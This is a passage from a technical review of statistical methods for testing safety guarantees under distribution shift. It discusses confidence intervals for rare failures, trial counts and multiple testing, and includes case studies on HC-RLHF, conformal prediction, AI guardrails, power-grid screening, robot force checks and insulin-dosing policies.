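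The mistake persists in recent work. *Learning to Test* (Zheng, Deng and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that raises an alarm when new operating conditions could make a physical system unstable. Its graphs show alarm rates over 100 runs with suitable intervals, but its results table gives some error rates as "0.00 ± 0.00", even though zero errors in 100 runs is compatible with a true error rate of almost 3%.

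Three better intervals are available:

- The exact interval, also called Clopper–Pearson, uses binomial probabilities directly, as in the table above.
- The Wilson interval contains every rate p for which the observed rate is within a set number of standard errors, calculating the standard error from p instead of p̂. It therefore keeps a positive width at zero failures.
- A Bayesian interval combines the count with a prior distribution, which describes what the tester believed about the rate beforehand.

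Bowyer and colleagues recommend Wilson or Bayesian intervals because the exact interval is usually wider than necessary. One reason to prefer the exact interval in a safety test is that the Wilson upper bound can fall below the true failure rate more often than its confidence level allows. After 25 trials without a failure, the one-sided 95% Wilson bound is 9.8%, compared with 11.3% for the exact bound. If the true rate is 10%, 7.2% of 25-trial tests will have no failures, and in each of those the Wilson bound will be too low. A 95% bound should be too low in at most 5% of tests, and the exact bound meets that limit whatever the true rate.

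Bayesian bounds depend on the prior, and with no failures there is little data to outweigh it. After 25 clean trials, a uniform prior, under which every failure rate is equally likely, gives an upper bound of 10.9%. The Jeffreys prior, another standard choice when no prior knowledge is assumed, gives 7.3%. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that such priors can give conflicting advice and recommends using real prior information instead. That advice suits a decision about deployment better than a test of a proved guarantee, because a prior based on confidence in the proof would make the test less able to expose a mistake in the proof.

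Testers also need to check whether their software returns one-sided or two-sided intervals, because the upper end of a two-sided 90% exact interval is the one-sided 95% upper bound.

### Choosing the number of trials

A tester can choose the number of repetitions, n, by deciding how precise the estimated rate should be. Morris and colleagues give the formula n = p(1 − p)/SE², where p is the expected rate and SE is the standard error the tester will accept. For a rate near 5% and a standard error of half a percentage point, n is 1,900. Of the 87 simulation studies in their review that reported the number of repetitions, only four justified it, and the usual choices were 500 and 1,000.

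Someone testing a guarantee has a more specific question, which is whether the true rate exceeds δ by enough to matter. The tester first picks p₁, the lowest failure rate above δ that the test should reliably detect. The approximate number of trials is then:

n ≈ [1.645·√(δ(1 − δ)) + 1.282·√(p₁(1 − p₁))]² / (p₁ − δ)²

The number 1.645 limits the chance of reporting a violation to 5% when the true rate is δ, and 1.282 gives a 90% chance of detecting a true rate of p₁. For δ = 0.05, detecting a rate of 10% takes about 220 trials, 7% about 1,200 and 6% about 4,400. The formula relies on a normal approximation and can slightly underestimate the number of trials needed, so the tester should check the result with exact binomial probabilities.

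The next table gives exact limits for δ = 0.05. The middle columns list the failure counts that would show, with 95% confidence, that the true rate is below or above 5%. Counts between them are inconclusive. The last two columns give the chance of detecting a violation when the true rate is 7% or 10%.

| Trials | Shows a rate below 5% | Shows a rate above 5% | Detects 7% | Detects 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
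| 25 | No count can | 4 or more | 9% | 24% |
| 100 | 0 or 1 | 10 or more | 16% | 55% |
| 250 | 0 to 6 | 19 or more | 39% | 92% |
| 1,000 | 0 to 38 | 63 or more | 82% | Over 99% |

Small tests are still useful because faults can push the failure rate far above δ. The rare-group fault described earlier, with a failure rate of about 45%, would produce four or more failures in almost every 25-trial test, so 25 trials can expose a badly broken program. However, about three-quarters of such tests would miss an algorithm whose failure rate is twice δ.

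Fifty trials sit between these cases, as a study of driving shows. Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2025), in *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters*, trained five safety filters, which take over from a simulated car's normal controller when a crash looks likely. The filters differed only in their random starting weights. Over 50 overtaking manoeuvres each, they let the car crash or leave the road in 2%, 4%, 6%, 8% and 22% of runs. (Here a trial is one drive with a fixed filter, so the count estimates that filter's violation rate and not the failure rate of the training procedure.)

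One violation in 50 is compatible with a true rate of up to 9.1%, and four in 50 with a rate as low as 2.8%, so the best four filters could be equally safe. The fifth is clearly worse, since 11 violations in 50 imply a rate of at least about 13%. Tabbara and colleagues had expected violations to fall steadily as they made the filters more cautious, but this did not happen. They attribute this to the small number of trials and a shift between training and use.

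An inconclusive simulation is easier to extend than most experiments. Morris and colleagues advise saving the final state of the random-number generator so that the tester can continue from it. But a tester who keeps adding trials and stops as soon as the observed rate drops below δ will get favourable results too often. The tester therefore has to set the stopping rule before the first trial and account for every look at the data in the calculation.

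### Failures among trials and failures among returned models

The guarantee limits failures as a share of all trials. Someone who has just received a model from the algorithm may care more about another figure, the share of returned models that are unsafe. The two are related:

failure rate = solution rate × unsafe share of returned models

An algorithm with δ = 0.05 could return 40 models in 1,000 trials, all of them unsafe, and still meet the guarantee, because its failure rate is 4%. Another algorithm might return 800 models in as many trials, 40 of them unsafe. It has the same failure rate, but 95% of the models it returns are safe. Only the solution rate and the share of returned models that are unsafe distinguish the two algorithms.

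Every model an algorithm returns can be unsafe even when the algorithm is working correctly. If a shift makes the constraint impossible to satisfy, every candidate is unsafe, but a valid safety test still passes some by chance, in up to a fraction δ of trials. A solution rate near or below δ is therefore a warning, even when the failure rate is low. The guarantee allows the unsafe share of returned models to be as high as δ divided by the solution rate. With δ = 0.05, that is 10% if the algorithm returns a model in half of the trials and 50% if it returns one in a tenth of them.

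Morris and colleagues discuss a similar choice in clinical trials that select one treatment partway through and then estimate its effect. Researchers can report the error separately for each treatment the trial might select, or average it over all possible selections. Morris and colleagues consider separate reporting stricter and arguably more appropriate, because nobody is interested in the other treatments once one has been selected. The same reasoning supports reporting the share of returned models that are unsafe, but that share is the wrong figure to compare with δ, because the algorithm's guarantee does not limit it.

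Another of their simulations suggests why returned models can be riskier than the overall rate implies. They drew 30,000 samples of 30 normally distributed observations and calculated a 95% interval for the mean of each. Overall, 95.0% of the intervals contained the true mean. The proportion was 91.5% for the third of samples with the smallest estimated standard errors and 98.0% for the third with the largest.

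Morris and colleagues say this should not worry an ordinary analyst, who cannot know which third a sample belongs to. A Seldonian safety test, however, adds a margin that depends on the estimated standard error. If a sample happens to understate the variation, the margin is narrower and the candidate is more likely to pass. The guarantee allows for this over all trials, but the models that pass come disproportionately from the samples with the least reliable bounds.

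The uncertainty in the unsafe share depends on the number of models returned, which can be much smaller than the number of trials. If 1,000 trials return 40 models, all safe, the upper bound is 7.2% for the unsafe share but 0.3% for the failure rate. Taturyan and colleagues discarded the runs in which Shifty found no solution, which left as few as five of the ten runs at a setting. Even if all five models were safe, the true unsafe share could be as high as 45%.

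Some trials may crash or run out of time without returning either a model or No Solution Found. Counting these trials as safe can make the algorithm look safer than it is, and dropping them without saying so hides a change in the denominator. Morris and colleagues advise examining the number of missing results first, because results are rarely missing at random. In a shift test, crashes may be most common when the training sample contains very few members of the group that the shift will enlarge. The tester should report how many trials returned no result and give the failure rate both with those trials counted as safe and with them counted as unsafe.

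### How conformal error rates vary with the calibration set

Most conformal methods guarantee only an average error rate, so the error rate for a single calibration set can exceed the target without violating the guarantee. Suppose split conformal prediction uses n calibration cases and a target error rate of α, and there is no distribution shift. Coverage is the share of new cases for which the prediction set contains the right answer. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* shows that the distribution of coverage across calibration sets is at least as favourable as a Beta distribution with mean 1 − α and variance α(1 − α)/(n + 2). With 100 calibration cases and a target of 10%, that Beta distribution's standard deviation is √(0.09/102), or about 3 percentage points.

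*Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (2025) gives the exact parameters after rounding as m and n − m + 1, where m is (1 − α)(n + 1) rounded up (91 in the example). Under this distribution, 45% of calibration sets lead to an error rate above 10% and 5.5% lead to one above 15%, although the average error rate is just under 10%.

A drop in coverage from 90% to 87% after a simulated shift is weak evidence of harm if the tester used only one calibration set of 100 cases, because coverage varies between such sets with a standard deviation of 3 points. A more informative test compares coverage before and after the shift with the same calibration set, then repeats the comparison with many new sets. The average coverage over 100 independent sets has a standard deviation of 0.3 points. Adding more test cases measures the error rate for one calibration set more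 precisely but doesn't show how other sets would perform.

A finite test set adds variation to the measured coverage. *Conformal prediction for full and sparse polynomial chaos expansions* (2026) notes that measured coverage then follows a Beta-Binomial distribution, and that the extra variation is negligible with a million test cases or more. Much smaller test sets are often good enough. In the example, testing on 1,000 cases raises the standard deviation only from about 3.0 to 3.1 points, while testing on 100 raises it to 4.2.

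Larger calibration sets bring each error rate closer to the target. With 1,000 cases, about 96% of calibration sets give coverage between 88% and 92%, according to *Conformal inference for cell type annotation with graph-structured constraints* (2024). *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) also describes 1,000 cases as sufficient for most purposes. These figures apply only to unshifted data. A shift can move the centre of the distribution of coverage away from the target, and a larger calibration set then makes the method miss the target more consistently.

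The same distribution can turn the average guarantee into a high-probability one. Split conformal prediction scores each calibration case by how badly the model predicted it, then uses one of those scores as a cut-off. With 100 cases and a 10% target, it uses the 91st smallest score. Using the 96th instead makes the prediction sets larger, but keeps the error rate at or below 10% for 97.6% of calibration sets. A tester could then count each calibration set with an error rate above 10% as a failure and compare the failure rate with δ = 0.05, as for a Seldonian algorithm.

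### Testing many constraints, sizes and shifts

Published experiments usually test more than one setting. Suppose a tester examines 20 settings, and the true failure rate in each is exactly 5%, so the algorithm meets its stated confidence level in all of them. If the settings are independent and each has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% false-alarm chance equally among the settings, which leaves 0.25% for each. With 250 trials per setting, the number of failures needed to report a violation rises from 19 to 24. The correction remains valid when settings share training data, although it may then be stricter than necessary.

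The claim that the failure rate is below δ in all 20 settings needs no correction for multiple testing, as long as every setting separately passes a 5% test. If the true rate were δ or higher in even one setting, that setting would have at most a 5% chance of passing. But a good algorithm may not pass everywhere. If its true failure rate is 1%, and each setting has 59 trials with no failures allowed, its chance of passing all 20 independent settings is less than one in 100,000. With 250 trials and up to six failures allowed in each setting, the chance is about three-quarters.

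Consistent results across settings can be stronger evidence than the result from any one setting. An algorithm with a true failure rate of 10% has a 27% chance of at most one failure in 25 trials, but only about a two-in-a-million chance of doing this well in all of ten independent settings. Results like Shifty's are therefore good evidence against a fault that affects every setting. A fault that raised the failure rate to 10% in only one setting would still have a 27% chance of going unnoticed.

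This argument works only if the settings are independent. If a tester trains 25 models and evaluates each under ten deployments, there are 250 results but only 25 independent training runs. Bowyer and colleagues found that standard-error intervals perform poorly on small samples of grouped results, such as several questions about the same passage of text, even after the usual adjustment for grouping. Calculating a separate interval for each deployment, based on 25 trials, avoids this problem.

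Averaging over shifts can hide a violation. If an algorithm never fails under nine deployments and fails in 40% of trials under the tenth, its average failure rate is 4%. That is below δ = 0.05, but a guarantee for every distribution in Q does not hold if the tenth deployment belongs to Q. Morris and colleagues similarly advise against averaging over settings with different true parameters, because a method should perform well in each.

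The tester should report the highest failure rate across the settings, but the highest of many estimates is likely to be too high. If the true rate is 3% in all 20 settings and the tester runs 250 trials in each, the highest observed rate will typically be around 5%. Running new trials in the setting with the highest observed rate gives an estimate without this bias.

Picking the best result causes the opposite error. Prinster and colleagues point out that choosing the most ambitious policy that still looks safe favours policies whose estimated risk is too low. The same happens when a developer tries several versions of an algorithm and publishes the failure count of the best one. The published count should come from trials that were not used to choose the version.

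An algorithm with several constraints may also have several values of δ. The UMass regression task sets an upper and a lower limit on a model's error, each with δ = 0.1. A model's error cannot be both too high and too low, so the total failure rate is the sum of the two rates, and as many as 20% of trials could return an unsafe model without violating either guarantee. Before counting failures, the tester has to establish whether δ applies to each constraint separately or to all of them together.

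### What 30 trials show about a language-model method

High-Confidence Safe Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback (HC-RLHF), the method of Chittepu and colleagues, uses a learned scoring model, called the cost model, to rate a language model's harmfulness. During training, it adds a deliberately large safety margin to the average rating. The margin is four times the t-test margin for a batch of training data plus twice the margin for the held-out data.

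To check the guarantee, Chittepu and colleagues ran 30 trials with δ = 0.1, using the smallest of their three language models to save computing time. Each trial drew 1,000 training examples by resampling. None of the resulting models was unsafe when evaluated on a large held-out dataset. They report a failure rate of 0 with a standard deviation of 0, but the exact 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 9.5%.

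The trials produced no failures, and there were just enough of them to support δ = 0.1, which requires at least 29 trials without a failure. They were too few to support δ = 0.05, which requires at least 59. A single failure would have raised the upper bound on the failure rate to 14.9%. The bound applies to one language model, one training-set size and one harmfulness limit, in repeated samples from the same data.

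All 30 candidates passed the safety test, so the failure rate equals the unsafe share of returned models. The results would have been identical if a programming error had made the test pass every candidate. The 30 trials support the claim that the whole procedure rarely returned an unsafe model in this setting, but they provide almost no evidence that the safety test can stop one. A more demanding experiment would set the harmfulness limit close to the levels that candidates reach, so that some fall on each side of it.

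The second experiment used stricter limits, a larger language model and 72,000 training examples. It compared HC-RLHF with Safe RLHF, an earlier method without a guarantee. The tolerance τ is the highest average harmfulness score allowed, so lower values are stricter.

| Tolerance τ | 0 | −4 | −7 | −9 | −12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | Safe | Safe | Safe | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| HC-RLHF | Safe | Safe | Safe | Safe | Safe |

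Each entry comes from a single trial. One success gives an upper bound of 95% on the failure rate, so no entry for HC-RLHF provides much evidence about its guarantee. Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that one trial cannot establish Safe RLHF's failure rate, and the same is true for their own method. The table does suggest that τ = 0, the limit used in the 30 trials, was easy to meet, since even the method without a guarantee met it.

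What counts as a failure also depends on the cost model. Chittepu and colleagues note that training against a learned helpfulness score can raise the score while the real quality of responses falls, and a learned harmfulness score could be misleading in the same way. They also had another language model compare responses to 100 new prompts. It rated HC-RLHF's response less harmful than Safe RLHF's for 46 prompts and more harmful for 29, with 25 ties. This is some evidence that the improvement is not limited to the cost model's ratings, but it doesn't measure how often HC-RLHF returns a model that exceeds a fixed limit on harmfulness.

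None of these trials simulated a shift. A first shift test would need no new training. The tester could evaluate the same 30 models on prompt sets with increasing shares of harmful requests and count the failures at each share. If all 30 stayed safe at a given share, the failure rate there would have the same upper bound of 9.5%. Failures on the altered prompts would not contradict the guarantee, which assumes the prompt distribution stays the same.

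## What shift tests have found for predictors, guardrails and control policies

Researchers have run shift tests on prediction intervals, AI guardrails, power grids, robots and insulin dosing. Most experiments report an average, such as the share of correct predictions or the time a patient spends in a safe range. Such averages can test a guarantee about an average, but few experiments count unsafe results and compare their frequency with δ.

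### Covariate shift and weighted conformal prediction

For numerical predictions, the half-width of a split conformal interval is a cut-off taken from the calibration errors. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* uses an input with only two values to explain how a covariate shift makes that cut-off wrong. For example, suppose errors are spread evenly from 0 to 1 on easy cases and from 0 to 3 on hard ones, and 80% of calibration cases are easy. A half-width of 1.5 covers every easy case and half of the hard ones, or 90% of cases overall. If half of the deployment cases are hard, the same half-width covers only 75%.

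*Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues, 2019) introduced weighted conformal prediction to correct the cut-off. The method counts each calibration error in proportion to its importance weight, w(x). In the example, the weights are 0.625 for easy cases and 2.5 for hard ones. The half-width rises to 2.4, which covers 80% of the hard cases and brings total coverage back to 90%.

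The method also sets aside some weight for the new case, whose error is unknown and therefore counts as infinite. With n calibration cases, its share of the total is

w(x) / (w(x₁) + … + w(xₙ) + w(x))

If this share is above 10% and the target is 90%, the interval becomes infinitely wide. Such an interval always contains the right answer but is useless, so testers should report interval widths alongside coverage.

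Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on 1,503 measurements of the noise made by aircraft wing sections, with five inputs. In each of 5,000 trials, they randomly split the data, using a quarter to fit a linear regression, a quarter to calibrate the intervals and half to test them. To simulate the shift, they drew a second test set from the first, with replacement, choosing each record with probability proportional to exp(−x₁ + x₅), where x₁ is the logarithm of the sound's frequency and x₅ is the logarithm of a thickness related to the airflow over the surface. With this weighting, called an exponential tilt, raising x₅ by one unit or lowering x₁ by one makes a record about 2.7 times as likely to be drawn. Each record keeps its outcome, so this is a covariate shift.

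| Test data | Method | Average coverage (target 90%) |
|---|---|---|
| Unshifted | Ordinary | 90.2% |
| Shifted | Ordinary | 82.2% |
| Shifted | Weighted, known weights | 90.8% |
| Shifted | Weighted, estimated weights | 91.0% |

The shift raised the ordinary method's miss rate from 9.8% to 17.8%. Using the known weights restored coverage, as the theorem implies. To estimate the weights, Tibshirani and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish calibration inputs from shifted ones, then used its odds, p/(1 − p), as the weight. This requires inputs from deployment but not their outcomes.

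Logistic regression had an advantage as the classifier because its formula has the same form as the exponential tilt. Random forests reached the same average coverage without this advantage. However, they gave about 2% of inputs a probability of exactly 1, which makes the weight infinite, so Tibshirani and colleagues kept the probabilities between 0.01 and 0.99. Some of the resulting intervals were still much longer than those from logistic regression.

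Coverage varied more from trial to trial with weighting than it did on unshifted data. To find out why, the researchers ran the ordinary method on unshifted data with fewer calibration cases, matching the effective sample size of the weighted data. Coverage varied by almost the same amount, so the smaller effective sample explains the extra variation. Weighting preserves average coverage but makes the coverage from any one calibration set less predictable. The experiment is a sound test of the method's only guarantee, which is for average coverage.

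### A guardrail under two kinds of shift

Many AI systems have a guardrail that lets the system act only when its confidence is high enough and otherwise passes the case to a person. Priye, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Available Guardrails*, study how to certify the precision of such a guardrail, meaning the share of the cases it lets through that the system gets right. Their usual target is 0.90.

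For each group of requests, the method starts with a strict confidence threshold and calculates an exact binomial upper bound on the error rate among the requests that would be served at that threshold. It lowers the threshold step by step while the bound stays at or below 10%. With probability at least 1 − δ, every certified group has a true error rate of at most 10%. If a group fails the first test, it gets no certificate and its requests are not served, much as an algorithm might return No Solution Found.

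The shift experiments used CLINC150, a collection of requests to a digital assistant, some of them out of scope, meaning the assistant doesn't handle those tasks. Priye and colleagues trained five classifiers and ran 30 repetitions with each. In the first series, they changed only the share of out-of-scope requests, which is a label shift. When that share was 30%, the precision of a guardrail with its old thresholds fell to 0.753.

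Exact reweighting raised precision to 0.935, but the guardrail then served only 45.5% of requests. The method uses the known old and new shares of out-of-scope requests, and discards certification cases at random until the mix matches deployment. Raising the out-of-scope share from 6.25% to 30% gives those requests a weight of 4.8, so only about one case in five is kept. A smaller sample gives a looser upper bound, so the guardrail needs stricter thresholds to pass. The harder mix also reduces how many requests the guardrail can serve safely.

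With estimated weights, the guardrail served 68.7% of requests at a precision of 0.867, so its error rate was 13.3%, above the 10% limit. Estimated weights worked as well as known ones in the wing-noise experiment, but here they would have given users a certificate that was wrong on average.

The second series simulated an outcome shift, in which the requests stayed the same but some of the classifier's confident, correct answers became errors. Reweighting cannot help because the inputs are as common as before, so every weight is 1. With a shift of 5%, recertifying on newly labelled deployment data gave a precision of 0.913, but the guardrail served only 51.7% of requests. With a shift of 10%, no repetition produced a certificate. Turning a tenth of the confident, correct answers into errors would make the error rate at least 10% even among the most confident answers, so no threshold could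 leave a margin.

Certification requires a large number of cases well before that point. Priye and colleagues calculate that certifying fifty groups at δ = 0.05, with an 80% chance of success for each, takes 450 served cases per group if the true error rate is 5% and 13,407 if it is 9%.

Monitoring was too slow to make up for this. Priye and colleagues labelled 5% of the traffic and checked two warning signals at 40 points. The monitor detected a 2.5% outcome shift within 2,000 probes only 11.3% of the time.

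These shift results are averages, and the precision figures leave out repetitions in which the guardrail served nobody. An average precision of 0.935 does not show how many certificates covered a group whose true precision was below 0.90, which is the number to compare with δ. Priye and colleagues made that comparison on synthetic data without a shift and found no excess failures in 1,770 settings.

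Unlabelled inputs can help with an outcome shift if the researcher assumes a model linking the change in outcomes to the change in inputs. *Conformal Prediction under Exponential-Tilt Joint Shift* (Choi, 2026) compares two ways of using such a model. One only weights the calibration cases, and the other also adjusts the predictions. In a synthetic regression task where the assumed model was correct and the inputs were informative about the shift, both methods kept coverage close to the target, and adjusting the predictions made the intervals about 30% shorter. In a classification task, and in a regression task whose inputs were barely informative about the change in outcomes, the adjustment could greatly reduce coverage. Choi warns that good coverage from weighting alone does not mean the adjustment is safe.

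### Power grids and a misleading risk score

Grid operators need to know whether the network would stay within its limits if any single line failed. A full calculation takes about 12 milliseconds per possible outage on a medium-sized test network, and operators have to repeat it for hundreds of outages after every change. To save time, they score each outage's risk with a fast linear approximation and skip the full calculation for outages that look harmless.

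Manoharan (2026), in *Audited Selective Verification for Risk-Controlled N-1 Thermal Contingency Screening under Deployment Shift*, tested this shortcut on three public network models while increasing electricity demand. At most 15% of skipped outages were allowed to overload a line. A fixed threshold calibrated on past data stayed within this limit on the network with 300 buses (connection points). On the networks with 118 and 1,354 buses, between 50% and 86% of skipped outages would have overloaded a line.

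An adaptive threshold, which moves after each observed outcome, did better but still exceeded the limit on the same two networks because the risk score was wrong. On the largest network under heavy load, the approximation predicted no overload for 97% of the outages that did cause one. Tightening a threshold removes the outages with the worst scores first, but these missed outages had some of the best scores, so the adaptive method could not bring the rate much below 50%. Adding a 10% safety margin to the approximation did not help either. The rate was 33.6% with the margin and 33.5% without it.

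Manoharan's alternative uses the risk score only to save work:

1. Pick a random sample of the current outages, without regard to their outcomes, and run the full calculation on each.
2. Start with the strictest threshold and calculate an exact upper bound on the overload rate among the sampled outages it would skip. Loosen the threshold for as long as the bound stays at or below 15%.
3. Run the full calculation on every outage above the final threshold and skip the rest.

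With probability at least 0.9, no more than 15% of the outages below the threshold cause an overload. The guarantee holds under any shift because the sample comes from the deployment distribution. If the risk score is poor, the method runs more full calculations but remains valid. The method needs the true answer for each sampled case immediately, however. A grid operator can calculate that answer, but a lender would have to wait months to see whether a borrower repays.

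Unlike the conformal and guardrail experiments, this study compares δ with how often the method failed under stress. Manoharan randomly divided the simulated outages into groups of about a thousand, ran the method on each group, and repeated this 40 times with new samples. On the 118-bus network, the overload rate among unchecked outages exceeded 15% in 5.8% of 1,360 groups. It never exceeded 15% in 1,000 groups on the 300-bus network or in 4,160 groups on the largest network. All three frequencies are below the allowed 10%.

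Random grouping mixes calm and stressed conditions, which could hide a problem that occurs only under stress. A second test avoids this by treating each state of the network as its own group. The limit held in all roughly 396,000 groups, though the smaller samples made the method more cautious.

In another experiment, the shift came from a change of controller. The past data came from a simple rule for sharing out generation, while the new controller minimised cost without considering line failures. The share of outages that would overload a line rose from 30% to 61%. Of the outages skipped by the old fixed threshold, 16.6% would have overloaded a line, compared with 4.3% of those skipped by the sampling method, which had to run 84% of the full calculations. The study reports only these single rates for this experiment, not how often the limit failed.

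### A robot policy and what "holds" means

In *BOKBO*, Singh, Happi and colleagues (2026) tested a safety check for a simulated robot arm. A model controls the arm by turning camera images and a written instruction into movements. It generates several versions of each movement by adding random noise, and a scoring rule picks the best. BOKBO uses a separately trained predictor to estimate the risk that the chosen movement would press too hard on an object. If that risk is above a calibrated threshold, the arm does not move. The target was for at most 5% of executed movements to break the force limit, compared with 8.6% without the check.

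Singh and colleagues calibrated the threshold on noise levels from 0.02 to 0.20 and tested it in five conditions. They repeatedly split the data at random into training, calibration and test sets, and measured the violation rate on each test set.

| Test condition | Median violation rate | Splits at or below 5% | Movements executed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No shift | 2.7% | 86% | 78% |
| Higher temperature setting | 4.1% | 81% | 71% |
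| Objects not used in calibration | 3.8% | 78% | 69% |
| Different set of tasks | 4.4% | 79% | 72% |
| Noise of 0.25, above the calibrated range | 8.7% | 34% | 84% |

The paper says the bound survived four shifts, but its table shows the bound passing under only three, plus the unshifted control. The paper counts a condition as a pass when the median violation rate across splits is below 5%. Even in the conditions that passed, the violation rate exceeded 5% in 14% to 22% of splits. At a noise level of 0.25, it exceeded 5% in 66% of splits.

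Singh and colleagues apply the same generous standard to new tasks. They trained the predictor on seven tasks and tested it on three others. The median violation rates on those three were 5.2%, 5.7% and 9.4%, all above the limit, but they count two as successes.

BOKBO guarantees an average violation rate, with no δ, so the 86% should not be read as a confidence level. The guarantee should be checked against the mean violation rate over the splits, because the median can be within the 5% limit when the mean is not. For example, if 60% of splits have a violation rate of 3% and the rest have 12%, the median is 3% but the mean is 6.6%. Small test sets also make some splits exceed the limit by chance. With 75 test movements and 78% of them executed, three violations are enough to exceed 5%, and a system with a true rate of 3% would have three or more about a quarter of the time. In an experiment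 with five times as much data and no shift, 94% of splits stayed within the limit.

BOKBO's calibration rule also does not match its stated guarantee. The rule limits executed violations as a share of all proposed movements, while the theorem states a limit on violations as a share of executed movements.

This gap is visible when the predictor is poor. Singh and colleagues also used the controller's own confidence as the risk score, but it had almost no relationship with violations. With a useless score, about 8.6% of executed movements would break the limit at any threshold. The calibration rule would be satisfied if the arm executed about 58% of movements, since 0.58 × 8.6% is 5%, but the violation rate among executed movements would still be 8.6%. In the experiment, the confidence score kept that rate within 5% in only 15% of splits, even without a shift. If the theorem held for any score,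 as stated in its proof, the average rate should have stayed within 5%.

Another cause of the failure under heavy noise is that noise that strong was new to the predictor, so its scores no longer matched the danger. The median violation rate rose from 4.4% at a noise level of 0.20 to 5.4% at 0.21, 6.3% at 0.22, 8.7% at 0.25 and 11.2% at 0.30. The check should have blocked more movements as they became riskier, but the arm executed 84% of them at 0.25, compared with 78% without a shift. Singh and colleagues recommend calibrating on a somewhat wider range of noise than expected in use.

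### Warning systems for robots and aircraft

Other methods leave the controller unchanged and raise an alarm when a failure looks likely. *SAFECAST* (Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues, 2026) trains a failure detector on a robot controller's internal states and sets its alarm threshold with conformal prediction. To prepare the detector for deployment, it adds training and calibration runs with distracting objects and reworded instructions. On a real robot, these additions raised the F1 score, which accounts for both missed failures and false alarms, from 0.41 to 0.54 with one of the two controllers tested.

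These results show that the detector improved, but they don't test its conformal guarantee. The calibration level α is meant to limit false alarms during successful runs, so a test would compare the false-alarm rate with α at each level. Rajaprakash and colleagues instead average the F1 score over nine levels from 0.1 to 0.9.

Zhao and colleagues compared their method with its stated target in an aircraft example. The system predicts the next few heights and gives a lower bound on how far the aircraft will stay above a safety limit. The bound should be correct for at least 80% of flights. They ran 50 repetitions, each with 2,000 calibration flights and 100 test flights, and allowed for a shift with a total variation distance of 0.142 in the prediction scores. The method reached 80% with this allowance and fell short without it.

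They also tested a more cautious method, which gives a separate bound for each future moment. It reached 80% with or without the allowance, so the shift was too mild to show whether the allowance was needed for that method. The allowance was also based on an estimate of the actual shift, which a user would not usually have before deployment.

### Insulin policies on unseen patients

Safe reinforcement learning trains a controller, called a policy, by trial and error to earn as much reward as possible while keeping its expected cost, a measure of unsafe behaviour, below a limit. The limit applies to the training environment, and these methods usually give no probability that the policy will stay safe elsewhere.

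Kwon and colleagues tested eight such algorithms on a diabetes simulator. The policies recommend insulin doses and meals, and the simulated patient may or may not follow the advice. The patients had type 1 diabetes, type 2 diabetes with an insulin pump, or type 2 diabetes without one, and each category included children, adolescents and adults. For each of the nine resulting groups, the researchers trained every algorithm on one virtual patient, then tested the policy on nine others who absorbed insulin and responded to it differently. Training episodes lasted one day, and test episodes lasted seven.

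The tests measured the percentage of time that blood sugar stayed between 70 and 180 mg/dL, and a risk index that gives extra weight to dangerously low values. Examples of the safety limits are more than 80% of time in range and a risk index below 5.

| Algorithm | Time in range, training patient | Time in range, unseen patients | Risk index, training patient | Risk index, unseen patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
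| CPO | 87.3% | 76.7% | 4.1 | 5.7 |
| CUP | 89.4% | 77.7% | 3.3 | 5.9 |
| FOCOPS | 88.1% | 75.4% | 3.5 | 6.3 |
| CRPO | 84.9% | 74.5% | 4.1 | 6.1 |
| PPO-Lag | 85.3% | 75.2% | 4.1 | 6.2 |
| RCPO | 83.0% | 74.1% | 4.7 | 6.4 |
| TRPO-Lag | 82.8% | 74.4% | 4.8 | 6.6 |
| PCPO | 36.7% | 38.8% | 20.3 | 20.0 |

Seven of the eight algorithms met both limits on the training patient, but all seven missed both on unseen patients. Their time in range fell by 8 to 13 percentage points, or about two to three hours a day. The eighth, PCPO, was already unsafe on the training patient, so its small improvement on unseen patients means little.

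Some of the algorithms enforce the cost limit by adding a penalty whose weight changes during training, while others restrict each policy update. The losses were still similar, which suggests a shared cause. Each algorithm learned to control one patient's metabolism, and nothing in training required the policy to be safe for anyone else. Training on several patients might have narrowed the gap, but Kwon and colleagues used only one, to represent settings where patient data are scarce.

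These results measure average safety. An average of 76% could mean that all nine patients spent 76% of their time in range, or that eight spent 82% and one spent 28%. Counting failures would require defining an unsafe policy, for example as one that lets any patient fall below a limit. The clinical limits also differ from the cost the algorithms were trained to control, which includes penalties for intervening too often.

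### Filtering actions at run time

Kwon and colleagues then added a filter, which they call a shield, between the trained policy and the patient. The filter pairs the policy's most probable insulin doses with possible meals and forecasts blood sugar for each pair. It lowers the probability of any action whose forecast falls below 80 mg/dL or rises too high. If blood sugar is already below 60, the filter blocks insulin and recommends carbohydrates. The forecasting model adapts to each patient using recent readings, so the policy needs no retraining.

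The next table combines the published results for the eight algorithms. The middle columns show how many algorithms met both limits on average, first without the filter and then with it.

| Type of diabetes | Average gain in time in range | Met both limits without filter | Met both limits with filter | Blood sugar became more variable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type 1 | 4.5 points | 1 of 8 | 6 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
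| Type 2, with pump | 7.8 points | 1 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 2 of 8 |
| Type 2, without pump | 4.4 points | 0 of 8 | 3 of 8 | 3 of 8 |

For type 1 diabetes, the paper's text gives an average gain of 6.08 points, close to the average for the six algorithms that improved. The largest gains were for type 2 diabetes with a pump, where PPO-Lag gained 14.2 points and CPO gained 13.5. Without a pump, time in range rose slightly with PPO-Lag, RCPO and TRPO-Lag, but blood sugar swings became larger.

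The filter did little to improve bad policies, because it mostly adjusts the probabilities of actions a policy is already likely to take. PCPO, one such policy, gained at most about 3 points. A simpler filter with fixed rules sometimes did better with bad policies, but it often made control worse with most other policies. This simpler filter corrected high blood sugar so strongly that levels fell too low, then recommended food, which raised them again.

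Kwon and colleagues also prove a probabilistic guarantee for the filter. Suppose that, for any given action, the probability that the forecast is ever more than 10 mg/dL too high is at most α. If the filter allows only actions whose forecast stays at or above 80 mg/dL, an allowed action should keep blood sugar at or above 70 mg/dL with probability at least 1 − α.

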